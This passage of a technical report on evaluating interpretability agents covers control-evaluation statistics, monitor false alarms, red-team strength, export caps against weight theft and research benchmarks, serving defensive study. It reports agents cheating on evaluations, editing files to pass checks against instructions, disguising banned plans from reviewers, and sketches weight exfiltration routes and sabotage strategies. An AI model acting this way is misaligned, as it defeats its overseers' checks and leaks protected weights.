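where $n$ is the number of tasks under each regime. Getting this down to 5 points takes roughly 770 tasks per regime if the regimes use different tasks. With only 60, the margin is about 18 points, and the steps from 50 to 55 to 60 per cent in the example would tell the developer almost nothing. Even 770 isn't generous when the gap itself is 5 points. An 80 per cent chance of detecting such a gap takes about 1,570 tasks per regime.

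In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends comparing results question by question on a shared set. This suits comparisons of access regimes because a task that is hard under one regime will often be hard under another, so pairing the results by task cancels much of the noise. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the number of tasks required for the 5-point margin, to about 385.

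More tasks are needed again when the tasks are related. On a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, Miller found that the true standard error was three times the one a simple calculation gives. Making up for that difference takes nine times as many questions. A developer that asks ten questions about each model organism could have a similar problem. The problem seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing that found typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60 per cent too small.

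### False alarms

The attack rates depend partly on a monitor, which makes errors. Suppose 1 per cent of an agent's runs contain an attack, and the monitor flags 80 per cent of the attacks and 5 per cent of the honest runs. Out of 10,000 runs, it flags 80 of the 100 attacks and 495 of the 9,900 honest runs. Only 80 of the 575 flagged runs, or about 14 per cent, contain an attack.

A control evaluation can hide this problem. If half of its runs are hostile, 94 per cent of the same monitor's alarms will be real. But if a deployed agent attacked once in 10,000 runs, only about one alarm in 600 would be real, and human reviewers might well stop taking alarms seriously. The developer should therefore report the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately, then work out what they imply at different assumed attack rates.

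One remedy is to check the alarms again. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests first using monitors that need little compute, then sending suspicious cases to slower, more reliable ones. Suppose a second monitor confirms 90 per cent of the real attacks it receives and only 5 per cent of the false alarms. Across the 10,000 runs, this leaves 72 real alarms and about 25 false ones, so roughly three-quarters are real. But 28 attacks now escape instead of 20. The calculation assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful if the same language model drives both.

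False alarms also reduce usefulness. If the monitor stops 5 per cent of honest runs regardless of their quality, a regime's score falls from 50 to 47.5 per cent. This 2.5-point loss is half the apparent gain from moving to remote code.

### What a weak red team does to the result

A weak red team probably inflates the safety scores of the most restricted regimes more than those of the others. Copying weights already on the agent's machine may take little skill, while extracting protected data through a narrow interface could take a lot. A mediocre red team would then record many thefts under direct weight access and none under the narrow interface, as in the invented table. The developer couldn't tell from the table alone whether the interface was secure or the red team wasn't skilled enough.

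An attacker's skill can make a large difference. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new hijacking attacks for one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On tasks they had not used to develop the attacks, the success rate rose from 11 per cent for the best existing attack to 81 per cent for the best new one. A similar proportional increase would raise the 2 thefts under remote code to about 15, not far below the 20 under direct weights.

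Persistence also helps attackers. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 hijacking attempts against 13 leading models and found at least one successful attack on every model. These were outsiders trying to misdirect an agent, so the figures don't carry over to an agent that is itself hostile. The results may still be useful for planning, because attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker models, but not the other way round. If access regimes behave similarly, a red team should develop attacks on the most restricted regime and then try them on the others.

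Kaur recommends testing the red team on a positive control, a case where the evaluators know that an attack is possible. For an interpretability agent, this could be a copy of the interface with a deliberate flaw. Suppose red-team campaigns succeed against 90 per cent of flawed interfaces and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then cuts the odds that an interface is flawed by a factor of nine. If campaigns instead succeed against 85 per cent of acceptable interfaces, perhaps because the referee counts trivial leaks as theft, a failure cuts the odds by only a third.

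A planted flaw may be easier to find than a real one, so a good result on the control can overstate the red team's skill. An AI system playing the attacker might also hold back if it recognises that it is being tested.

### How the scoring rule can decide the result

Usefulness depends on which answers the referee accepts, and cheating makes that hard to decide. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, faced this problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was measuring the model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

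METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95 per cent interval 5 to 40 hours). Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR didn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

Part of the problem was a shortage of long tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, and excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

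Much less cheating could still affect a comparison of access regimes. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's records for cases where a model had solved a task by exploiting a flaw in the test. They found rates of at least 0.3 per cent on one public benchmark, 0.1 and 0.2 per cent for two kinds of cheating on another, and 4.8 per cent on an internal cybersecurity benchmark. The last figure is almost as large as the 5-point gaps in the invented example.

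Safety scores can have the same problem. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that models' relative failure rates changed with the definition of failure.

For interpretability agents, cheating is likely to raise usefulness scores most in the regimes with the most access. An agent asked to find a model's hidden behaviour might come across a training file that describes it, and report that description without examining the model. Suppose 12 of the 60 percentage points that direct weights scored for usefulness came from such answers. Usefulness would be 60 per cent if the referee accepted them, 48 per cent if the referee counted them as failures, and about 55 per cent if the referee left those tasks out. At 48 per cent, the narrow interface beats direct weights on every score, so the developer can discard direct weights.

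Counting such answers as failures seems the best rule for this purpose, because a developer investigating an unknown behaviour won't have a file that contains the answer. Some cheating should also count against the safety score. If an agent with honest instructions alters the program that scores its work, it has tampered with a measurement, even though nobody told it to attack.

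## What an export limit can guarantee, by calculation

Even if a red team fails 60 times to steal a model, a better one might succeed. A hard limit on outgoing data supports a stronger claim. If at most $B$ bytes leave a system, whoever is inside can steal at most $B$ bytes, regardless of their skill or intentions.

This follows from counting. A message of $b$ bits can take at most $2^b$ different forms, so its recipient can tell apart at most $2^b$ possibilities. If the secret is a random string of $n$ bits, the chance of reconstructing all of it from the message is at most

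$$\frac{2^b}{2^n} = 2^{-(n-b)}.$$

An attacker who is 100 bits short has less than one chance in $10^{30}$ of getting the whole string right. Real weights aren't random, and a copy with some errors may work well enough, so a developer needs a wide margin.

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argued for such a limit in February 2024 because model weights are enormous, whereas most files people want to protect, such as emails and source code, are small. The post suggests putting several independent data counters on the outgoing cable, some of them built from different hardware so that one hidden flaw can't disable them all. The count must include data carried by side channels, such as the timing of messages. The post gives the proposal a 25 per cent chance of cheaply preventing any theft that doesn't breach the building's physical security, and a 60 per cent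 chance of being a useful defence even without strong guarantees.

### The SL5 draft standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from AI companies and government, has since put the idea into a draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). Security Level 5 is the top level of a scale from a 2024 RAND report, and describes a system that could plausibly withstand top-priority operations by the world's most capable state hackers. The standard places the model's weights in a "Weight Enclave", an isolated part of a network with no outside connections. Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave the enclave. Software also monitors the traffic, but the cap should hold even if the software fails to detect an attack.

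This guarantee depends on the draft's stated assumption that the protected models are substantially larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Where that isn't true, the developer needs other controls. The draft doesn't give a figure for the cap, which would depend on the model's size and the expected attacker. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media, so the guarantee also depends on the people who handle those media.

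Thiergart and colleagues put interpretability inside the enclave, alongside training and other work that needs the weights. They allow only tested, cryptographically signed code to run there and prohibit interactive coding. Experiments that AI models write and run belong in confined environments outside the enclave.

These rules don't suit an interpretability agent that writes its own code. Its programs need the target's internals, but they can't run next to the weights until someone has tested and signed them. The agent that Haklay and colleagues built would fit the rules much better, because a security team could approve its four functions once. An attacker might still combine approved operations to leak data. The draft therefore also calls for checks on sequences of operations, but it leaves open whether such checks are feasible for interpretability work.

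The draft treats misaligned models as a kind of insider threat but doesn't yet include measures specific to them. This matters little for the cap, which limits a hostile agent and a human spy equally.

### The arithmetic for interpretability

Whether the draft's assumption holds depends on what the agent needs to send out. The table uses a model with 70 billion parameters, activations 10,000 numbers wide, two bytes per number, and a sample cap of 100 megabytes a day, or about 9 kilobits a second.

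| What leaves | Size | Time under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| One steering vector | 20 kB | 17 seconds |
| A written report | 50 kB | 43 seconds |
| SAE features for a million activations | 600 MB | 6 days |
| An SAE with 100,000 features | 4 GB | 40 days |
| A million raw activations | 20 GB | 200 days |
| The model's weights | 140 GB | 3.8 years |
| 500 million raw activations, for training an SAE | 10 TB | 274 years |

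The third row assumes 100 active features per activation, with six bytes to record each one.

Up to 2,000 reports a day can leave freely. Raw activations have to stay inside the boundary, because seven million of them take up as much space as the entire model. Exporting the SAE's training data within a month would require a cap of about 333 gigabytes a day, and at that rate the model's weights could be exported in ten hours. The SAE should therefore be trained inside the boundary. The finished SAE is also large enough that the developer would probably want to keep it there.

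The comparison is more favourable for larger models, because doubling a model's width doubles the size of each activation but roughly quadruples the number of weights in each layer.

The developer also has to decide where to put the boundary. Redwood Research proposes an inner data centre for the weights, a middle one for approved researchers, and an outer one that communicates with the public, with upload limits on the inner two. Sending a large volume of activations to the middle data centre wouldn't weaken the limit on what reaches the outside world, but it would weaken the inner limit. An agent working in the middle data centre might then assemble its own copy of the model and run it without monitoring. Running the agent's code on the activations inside the inner data centre avoids the large transfer.

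### How compression changes the sums

The size of the weights on disk is only a starting point. Brown and Mazeika, in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, found that an attacker could compress a model by up to 16 times with minimal trade-offs, cutting the time for a theft from months to days. If weights of $W$ bytes can shrink by a factor of $k$, and the cap is $c$ bytes a day, the minimum time in days is

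$$T = \frac{W}{kc}.$$

With $k = 16$, the 140-gigabyte model shrinks to 8.75 gigabytes, and exporting it could take as little as 88 days under the sample cap. A cap of 24 megabytes a day would extend that to at least a year and still allow 480 reports a day, far more than anyone could read.

Exports under a daily cap also accumulate. At 24 megabytes a day, they reach 26 gigabytes in three years, enough for three compressed copies of the weights. A limit on the total is safer. One gigabyte over the model's life would allow 20,000 reports, but only 11 per cent of the compressed weights.

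Regularly reordering the model's neurons also helps defend against slow theft. It leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but makes pieces copied at different times harder to fit together. Redwood Research suggested this for models in general. An interpretability team would have to keep a secure record of every reordering, because its probes and SAEs refer to particular positions in the activations.

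Text can also be compressed, which helps the defender. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, use a method in which the sender and the receiver have the same small language model. A token (a word or part of a word) to which the model assigns probability $q$ takes about $-\log_2 q$ bits to send. A token with a probability of 90 per cent takes 0.15 bits, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes about 10. Most text is predictable enough that this saves a lot of space. Weights are generally harder to compress, and no model that both sides already share predicts them nearly as well.

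A general-purpose model compressed real chatbot conversations to 18 per cent of their original size, and versions tuned to each topic compressed them to 9 per cent. The original size is the size with every token coded at a fixed length, about 17 bits for a typical vocabulary. At 9 per cent, a 10,000-token report would shrink from about 21 kilobytes to 2. When the exact wording didn't need to be kept, asking the model for a succinct rewrite reduced its answers to competition maths problems to about 4 per cent.

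The most extreme method sends only ten yes-or-no answers. A small model attempts a problem, a stronger one answers ten questions about the attempt, and the small model tries again. On problems that only the stronger models had solved, this corrected 23 to 72 per cent of the small model's failures on easier benchmarks and 7 to 38 per cent on harder ones. Much of the gain came from the small model checking its own work. On one set of school maths problems, the small model corrected 23 per cent of its failures with the stronger model's answers and 19 per cent when it answered the questions itself.

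Compression matters most to companies that serve models to customers. A companion post, *text compression can be used to help secure model weights* (2026), estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model takes up about a terabyte. If the cap let all of that text through, an attacker could export the weights in about a day. Compressing the text tenfold would allow a cap ten times lower and extend this to about ten days, but an attacker who compressed the weights 16-fold would more than cancel the gain. An interpretability team is in a much better position because each of its reports is already millions of times smaller than the weights.

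Compressing text improves protection only if the developer also lowers the export limit. Rinberg and colleagues warn that compression lets an attacker send more protected information in each bit.

### Checking what leaves under the cap

The companion post presents the cap as a way to give people time to detect and stop an attack. One way to detect an attack is to check that outgoing text is what the model would have produced. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who controls the server running a model and hides data in its replies. A secure log records every reply with its prompt and the random seed used to generate it. A separate, trusted server then regenerates a random sample of the replies.

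If computers were perfectly consistent, each rerun would match exactly. In practice, small rounding differences sometimes change which token the model picks. The attacker can hide data only in choices that such differences could explain. If the checker would accept any token from a set $A_t$ at position $t$, the hidden message can contain at most

$$\sum_t \log_2 |A_t|$$

bits. In the experiments, about 2 per cent of positions left any real choice. If each of those allowed two tokens, the attacker would have an average of 0.02 bits per token to work with.

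For the largest model tested, which had 30 billion parameters, the check limited hidden data to under 0.5 per cent of the outgoing information, with a false-alarm rate below 1 per cent. Stealing a model would then take more than 200 times as long. This result depends on a trustworthy checking server, logs that nobody can secretly alter, a sample that the attacker can't predict, and no side channels.

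Such a check offers much less protection against a misaligned interpretability agent. It tests whether the text came from the model, so a misleading report written by a misaligned backbone would pass. Rinberg and colleagues exclude the related case in which a model reveals its own weights as part of its intended behaviour.

The same approach is more useful for the agent's measurements. A trusted server can rerun a random sample of the agent's tool calls and compare the readings with those in the report. Suppose each call independently has a 5 per cent chance of being rechecked. If the agent has falsified 100 readings, the chance of missing all of them is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6 per cent. If it has falsified only one, the chance of missing it is 95 per cent. A developer should therefore recheck every reading that an important conclusion depends on.

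### Harms that need almost no data

Small secrets fit under any practical cap. A 32-byte encryption key would fit into the 24-megabyte daily allowance 750,000 times, which is why Thiergart and colleagues require separate, hardware-protected storage for keys. A cap that allows ordinary reports would also allow an explanation of how a model comes to refuse harmful requests, so someone has to read such findings before they are exported.

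The secret part of a model organism can also be small. If researchers build one by training a LoRA add-on for a public model, only the add-on needs protecting. The companion post puts a typical add-on at 10 to 200 megabytes and estimates that a group of about 20 AI safety researchers sends out 0.7 gigabytes a day. At that rate, an add-on could be sent out in between 20 minutes and 8 hours. Even under the 24-megabyte daily cap, sending out a 200-megabyte add-on would take only about eight days.

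Tampering requires no outgoing data, because an agent can alter the target model or delete a log entry inside the boundary. Signed code and read-only storage can help prevent this.

An export cap can't block a sabotaged conclusion without also blocking a true one, because either can be very small. Whether a model has a hidden behaviour, for example, can be reported in a single bit. Under a tight cap, reviewers outside the boundary receive the conclusion without the activations behind it, so they need to be able to work inside, where they can repeat the agent's experiments and run their own without exporting the data.

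The cap also needs testing, because the calculation applies only to routes that the cap covers, and agents have exceeded their permissions in real incidents. A red team can look for routes out that the cap doesn't count, including any through the people who carry physical media. If it finds one, the developer has to close it or add its capacity to $B$.

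## Benchmarks of the agents' research

A usefulness score is the share of an agent's answers that are valid, so someone has to judge whether each answer is valid. This is unusually hard in interpretability because there is rarely an agreed answer to check against. Existing benchmarks compare the agent's answer with an expert's, test whether the agent can reproduce published work, or check the research itself for faults. None of the benchmarks described here compares access regimes, but a developer could adapt their scoring methods to do so.

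### Matching an expert's choice

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on finding the SAE feature that best represents a given concept, such as Portuguese text, cats or tax filing. The target model is Google's open-weight Gemma-2-9B-IT, and each SAE has 131,072 features. The benchmark has 20 tasks.

In each request, the agent submits up to 64 texts it has written and gets back either the features most active on them or measurements of features it names. It can't see raw activations, steer the model or use the internet. At the end it submits a single feature. Ten agents attempted every task three times, for a total of 600 investigations. These took about eight requests on average, few enough for a supervisor to read.

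Tan and colleagues use three measures to test the submitted feature on material the agent hasn't seen and compare it with a reference feature that experts chose.

Rank measures how prominent the feature is among all the features in the SAE when the model reads eight texts that express the concept. If the agent's feature has an average position of $r_f$ and the expert's has $r_e$, the score is

$$100 \times \frac{2r_e}{r_f + r_e},$$

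so a feature as prominent as the expert's scores 100.

Selectivity measures how well the feature separates those eight texts from 12 controls, which include near misses such as English text about Portuguese. The score is $100 \times \max(0, 2A-1)$, where $A$ is the chance that a random text expressing the concept activates the feature more than a random control does. A feature that separates the texts perfectly scores 100, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.

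Steering tests whether the feature can change what the model writes. The evaluators steer the model with the feature while it follows 20 ordinary instructions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then rates how strongly the concept appears in each answer, from 0 to 4. The score is the average gain over the higher-scoring of two baselines, the unaltered model and the model steered with a random vector of the same size, as a percentage of the maximum rating of 4.

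| Measure | Expert | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 100.0 | 75.4 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Selectivity | 98.9 | 92.9 (Kimi K3) |
| Steering | 57.8 | 31.5 (Grok 4.6) |
| Overall (mean of the three) | 85.6 | 65.8 (Kimi K3) |

The top three agents are within a point of one another overall, which is less than the typical variation between their runs.

Part of the experts' lead comes from the benchmark's design. The expert feature scores 100 on rank by definition, and the experts checked their choices against the same texts the benchmark uses to measure selectivity. The steering gap is harder to explain this way. The agents could not try steering before they submitted an answer, which may account for some of the gap. However, the experts also seem to have chosen most of their features by testing them on texts, so a steering tool might not have closed it.

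The overall score also depends heavily on rank. For Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol found a feature that separated the texts perfectly and steered slightly better than the expert's (88.8 against 85.0). But the feature's average position was 643, against 13 for the expert's, so Sol scored 4.0 on rank and 64.2 overall, against the expert's 95.0 overall. Sol would have scored higher than the expert if rank were excluded. A developer that wants features for steering would have good reason to prefer Sol's.

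Agents were often good at designing tests but worse at interpreting the results. When Claude Opus 5 was looking for a cat feature, it found a candidate that responded more strongly to "Copycat killer" than to a sentence about a cat, and correctly rejected it. On one Portuguese run, however, the same model submitted a feature that had responded more strongly to an English translation (4.50) than to the Portuguese original (3.81). That answer scored 13.9 overall. When GLM-5.2 was looking for a feature that detects clinical symptoms, it chose one that responded strongly to a patient history containing no symptoms, and dismissed this response as negligible in its report.

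In 27 of its 60 investigations, Claude Opus 5 measured the expert's feature and then submitted a different one. Some of those choices may have been sensible, because the expert's feature isn't always the best available. For property listings, the feature that agents chose most often scored 90 on steering, while the expert's scored 39. However, the agents' feature also made about a third of the model's answers incoherent.

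### Reproducing published findings

Haklay and colleagues tested their agent on six circuits that human researchers had already explained. Each circuit had between 8 and 64 components. A judge, OpenAI's GPT-5, matched each of the agent's explanations to one of the descriptions in the original publication. The agent got credit if the judge picked the researchers' description of that component.

For comparison, a one-shot system gave the same backbone model a fixed set of experimental results and asked for an explanation. It couldn't run follow-up experiments, yet it did about as well as the agent. Either the agent's extra experiments added little, or the scoring method didn't detect what they added.

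The published answer may be wrong or incomplete. Earlier researchers had described one attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous word. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts, it attended most to the previous word only 42 per cent of the time. An agent that described the head more accurately could therefore lose marks.

Memory may also have helped the systems perform well. The backbone model and the judge had both already learned the Mary-and-John circuit. Even on a less familiar circuit, the backbone could generate a plausible mechanism from the task alone. But when Haklay and colleagues scrambled the experimental results, the agent and the one-shot system responded similarly, and both became much less accurate once more than 70 per cent of the results were scrambled. Memory alone therefore can't explain their performance.

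A developer comparing access regimes could use a similar test as a baseline. If an agent scores 50 per cent with real access and 45 per cent with none, access has added only 5 percentage points. Withholding the results would probably make a fairer baseline than scrambling them, because scrambled results might mislead the agent.

Comparing final answers also ignores how the agent reached them. In the Haklay study, the agent wrote new prompts to challenge its hypotheses, but the scoring gave it no credit for doing so.

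*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* reduces the problems of disputed answers and memorization by using circuits with known functions. Each starts as a short program, such as one that calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x". Software turns the program into a small transformer, and further training makes its weights more realistic while preserving what each component does. The benchmark has 84 circuits with 163 components in total. The agent, HyVE, has to label each component's role, describe it in words and work out what the whole circuit does.

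| Backbone | Correct role labels | Description quality (0 to 1) | Correct account of the task | Code runs without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The role labels are the least demanding measure, because there are only five and an agent that always chose the most common one would be right 44 per cent of the time.

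Human raters examined 17 components in detail. The hypotheses from the three proprietary backbones nearly always followed from their observations, so the agents' main difficulty was testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half of its code runs failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote more reliable code but designed weaker tests.

Success on these artificial circuits didn't always carry over to a real model. HyVE also tried to explain ten components that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight correctly and two partly correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had given the best accounts of the artificial tasks, got one right and seven wrong, often because it mistook signals that merely correlated with the answer for causes.

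The study also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, on 31 of the circuits. Using the same underlying model as HyVE but no required workflow, it matched HyVE's 77 per cent accuracy on the overall task. But it ran a causal experiment in only 15 cases. It relied on observation in another 12, and in the remaining four it worked out the answer from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model. A score based on those final answers would therefore credit white-box access for some answers that didn't require it.

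### Checking the work without a reference answer

Most new research has no published answer to compare with, so Haklay and colleagues propose a test based on the target model's behaviour. Circuit researchers usually group attention heads that do the same job. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights shouldn't change the model's output much.

Each head has one set of weights (KQ) that determines which words it draws on and another (OV) that determines what information it passes along. The test swaps each set separately between two heads and measures how far the model's next-word predictions move. The distance between heads $i$ and $j$ is

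$$d(i,j)=\frac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{J_{KQ}(i,j)}+\sqrt{J_{OV}(i,j)}\right),$$

where $J$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. A good grouping puts heads close to others in their own group and further from the rest. The silhouette score measures this on a scale from −1 to 1.

Across five tasks, random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18, and the published groups between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's average scores ranged from −0.13 to 0.07 and were above chance on every task. On average it scored below the published groups, but its best run beat them on three of the five tasks. The test scores only the grouping, which is a large gap from a control perspective. An agent that grouped the heads correctly could describe their function falsely without lowering its score.

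*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) checks more of the research. Its AI reviewer, MechEvalAgent, reads a project's plan, report, code and data, reruns the experiments and fills in a checklist of yes-or-no questions. For coherence, it checks whether the code follows the plan and the evidence supports the conclusions. For reproducibility, it repeats the experiments without seeing the report, and a separate agent compares the results. It also tests whether the findings generalise to another model or new data.

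Bai and colleagues tested the reviewer on 30 interpretability projects. Agents produced 20 of them, half by repeating published work and half by exploring open questions, and people wrote the other ten. More than 90 per cent of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80 per cent failed at least one coherence check. The standard was strict because the reviewer ran three times and a failure in any run counted.

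Some of the faults were serious. One agent claimed that its evidence "strongly supports" a hypothesis even though its own measure of the circuit's performance was −4.2 per cent. Another reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples. The correlation on the full data was 0.72, so the shortcut had made the result look worse. The human projects also had faults, and one lacked the code for two of the experiments in its paper.

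Three of the study's authors reviewed the same projects with the same checklist, with one person reviewing each project. MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 failures they identified, plus 51 they had missed. If the people and the AI reviewer missed failures independently, and every reported failure was real, the overlap implies a total of about 153, including 15 that neither found. The true number is probably higher because some failures are hard for anyone to spot.

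The reviewer's agreement with the human reviewers was above 80 per cent when it could run the code, but about 45 per cent on average when it could read only the report or couldn't run anything. A developer that restricts the reviewer in the same way as the research agent could therefore lose much of the benefit of review.

The reviewer also needs restrictions, because in early runs it sometimes edited a project's source files to make them pass a check, despite instructions not to. A control evaluation would count such edits as tampering. Bai and colleagues responded with stricter instructions, file restrictions and version tracking.

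### What automatic scores reward

A feature label is simpler than a full research project, but an SAE can have hundreds of thousands of labels. Parkhamchuk and Payne manually checked 50 labels from Delphi, a program that prompts a language model to describe the pattern in some texts that activate a feature. Delphi isn't an agent and runs no follow-up experiments.

They judged 19 of the 50 labels faulty. Seven didn't capture the right range of activating texts, and another seven described the input when the feature was better explained by its effect on the next word. Three were unclear or too long, and two were factually wrong. The error rate in this sample was therefore 38 per cent counting every fault, or 4 per cent counting only factual errors.

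Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent that could test its hypotheses, including by steering the model. They scored labels mainly by whether another language model could use them to predict which texts or words would activate a feature. Over 27 features, the agent averaged 81.6 per cent and Delphi 83.8. Human interpretability researchers averaged 67.6, although Parkhamchuk and Payne considered the humans' labels better. For example, a person worked out that one feature anticipates words related to applications. That label scored 55 per cent at predicting which texts would activate the feature, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5.

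The scoring also changed how the agent worked. In one run, it tried 45 rewordings in pursuit of a 2 per cent improvement without doing any more experiments. It rarely used its steering tool, because steering results didn't improve the score. If a developer used the same score to compare access regimes, removing the steering tool would appear not to reduce the agent's usefulness.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, report a clearer benefit from repeated testing. Their agent improved on a one-shot label for 64 to 83 per cent of features, depending on the backbone model. But they counted a success if any of up to four revisions ranked above the one-shot label. With four revisions and five equally good labels, a random ranking would put a revision first 80 per cent of the time. This figure would be lower if the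 revisions were very similar to one another. A fairer test would compare the revisions with an equal number of new one-shot labels.

### Research with a measurable outcome

Some alignment research is much easier to score. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which Chen, Wen and Kirchner published on Anthropic's alignment science blog in August 2026, describes agents that try to train bad behaviour, such as deception or sycophancy, out of other models. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and mostly worked on small open-weight models. Each experiment produces a trained model, so an evaluator can test its behaviour without relying on the agent's explanation.

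For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved:

$$c=\frac{s-b}{1-b},$$

where $b$ is the original model's score, $s$ is the trained model's score and 1 is perfect. The evaluator takes the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, so an agent gets zero overall if it fails to improve on any of them. The agents never see the test questions, and a further benchmark stays hidden from them entirely. The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten of the behaviours in the study.

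Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours the researchers addressed. But the comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts.

The score could still miss some harm, because the check on general abilities could fail to detect drops of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by as much as 12 points. Those drops may partly be noise, but a saboteur could hide real damage of that size.

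A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent), although nobody had told the agents to cheat. In 26 cases, the agent reran the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten, it made training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer. Some attempts fell into more than one category. The monitor could read the agents' written reasoning, where they sometimes stated these intentions openly. The 2.4 per cent may be too low, because the monitor ran on the same model as the agents. Chen and colleagues also note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and a more determined agent might leave fewer clues.

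They caution that their results may not apply to research that is hard to supervise. Much interpretability research is hard to supervise because it produces claims about how a model works. Some of these claims can be tested by measuring an outcome, such as an agent's claim that a feature will steer a model towards Portuguese. Benchmarks such as AuditBench use model organisms to make other claims measurable.

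### Why errors are weak evidence of sabotage

A wrong conclusion is evidence of sabotage only to the extent that saboteurs reach wrong conclusions more often than honest agents do. If a saboteur always gets the answer wrong and an honest agent gets it wrong at rate $h$, a single error multiplies the odds of sabotage by $1/h$.

The odds rise by a factor of 2.6 if $h$ is 38 per cent and by a factor of 25 if it is 4 per cent. If a developer initially thinks one agent in 1,000 is a saboteur, one error would raise the probability that its agent is one to about 0.26 per cent in the first case and 2.4 per cent in the second. Both values of $h$ come from the 50 Delphi labels, so they are only illustrations. A developer would need to measure its own agent's honest error rate on its own tasks.

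Even a glaring error is weak evidence of sabotage. Claude Opus 5 submitted the feature that responded more to English than to Portuguese, a choice that contradicted measurements it had just made. A reviewer looking for sabotage would find that suspicious, but the agent had not been told to sabotage the task and had no obvious reason to do so.

Control evaluations also need more runs when honest agents make more errors. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-percentage-point rise in false conclusions, evaluators need about 380 honest runs and 380 hostile ones if the honest error rate is 4 per cent, and about 1,500 of each if it is 38 per cent.

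A developer may learn more from a pattern across many reports. If honest errors were equally likely to make a model look safer or more dangerous, the chance of ten in a row making it look safer would be 1 in 1,024. But honest errors may not be evenly split. Bai and colleagues found that research agents often reported positive results on weak evidence. The developer should therefore first run honest agents on model organisms to learn whether the agents' errors usually make a model look safer or more dangerous.

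A careful saboteur could avoid such a pattern by working accurately on routine tasks and misleading its readers only when a conclusion affects an important decision. Researchers have used simulations to test whether reviewers can spot deliberate errors of this kind. For conclusions that affect important decisions, the developer should have someone repeat the key experiments, even if the agent has a good record.

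## Experiments comparing black-box and white-box access

Withholding a model's internals from an interpretability agent makes theft and tampering harder, but it may also limit what the agent can discover. How much research a developer loses this way is disputed, and several experiments since late 2025 have tried to measure it.

### The case for deep access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued that outside auditors need to see inside the systems they examine. At the time, developers who let outsiders test their leading models generally gave them black-box access and a few documents.

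Their main objection is that a finite number of prompts can reveal a failure but can't show that there are none. Access to the internals widens the search. With gradients, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input will push a model towards failure, instead of guessing. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that a model has but doesn't normally show. Activations may also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a model panders to its users' politics. Chatting with the model yields only examples for or against this. If a classifier can't predict from the activations whether a user claimed to be conservative or liberal, the auditor has stronger evidence that the model isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics.

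Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any process on a model through an interface but can't copy its parameters. In their list of auditing techniques, this allows everything that full access does except copying. It closely resembles running remote code on activations and carries the same risk of leaking information about the weights. Their case for white-box access is therefore a strong argument against chat-only access, but it gives little reason to hand over the weights when auditors can use a well-designed interface instead.

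The paper's argument is also about what auditors could do. The paper reviews existing techniques and doesn't measure how often an auditor with access to a model's internals succeeds where an auditor without that access fails.

### Agents looking for hidden behaviour

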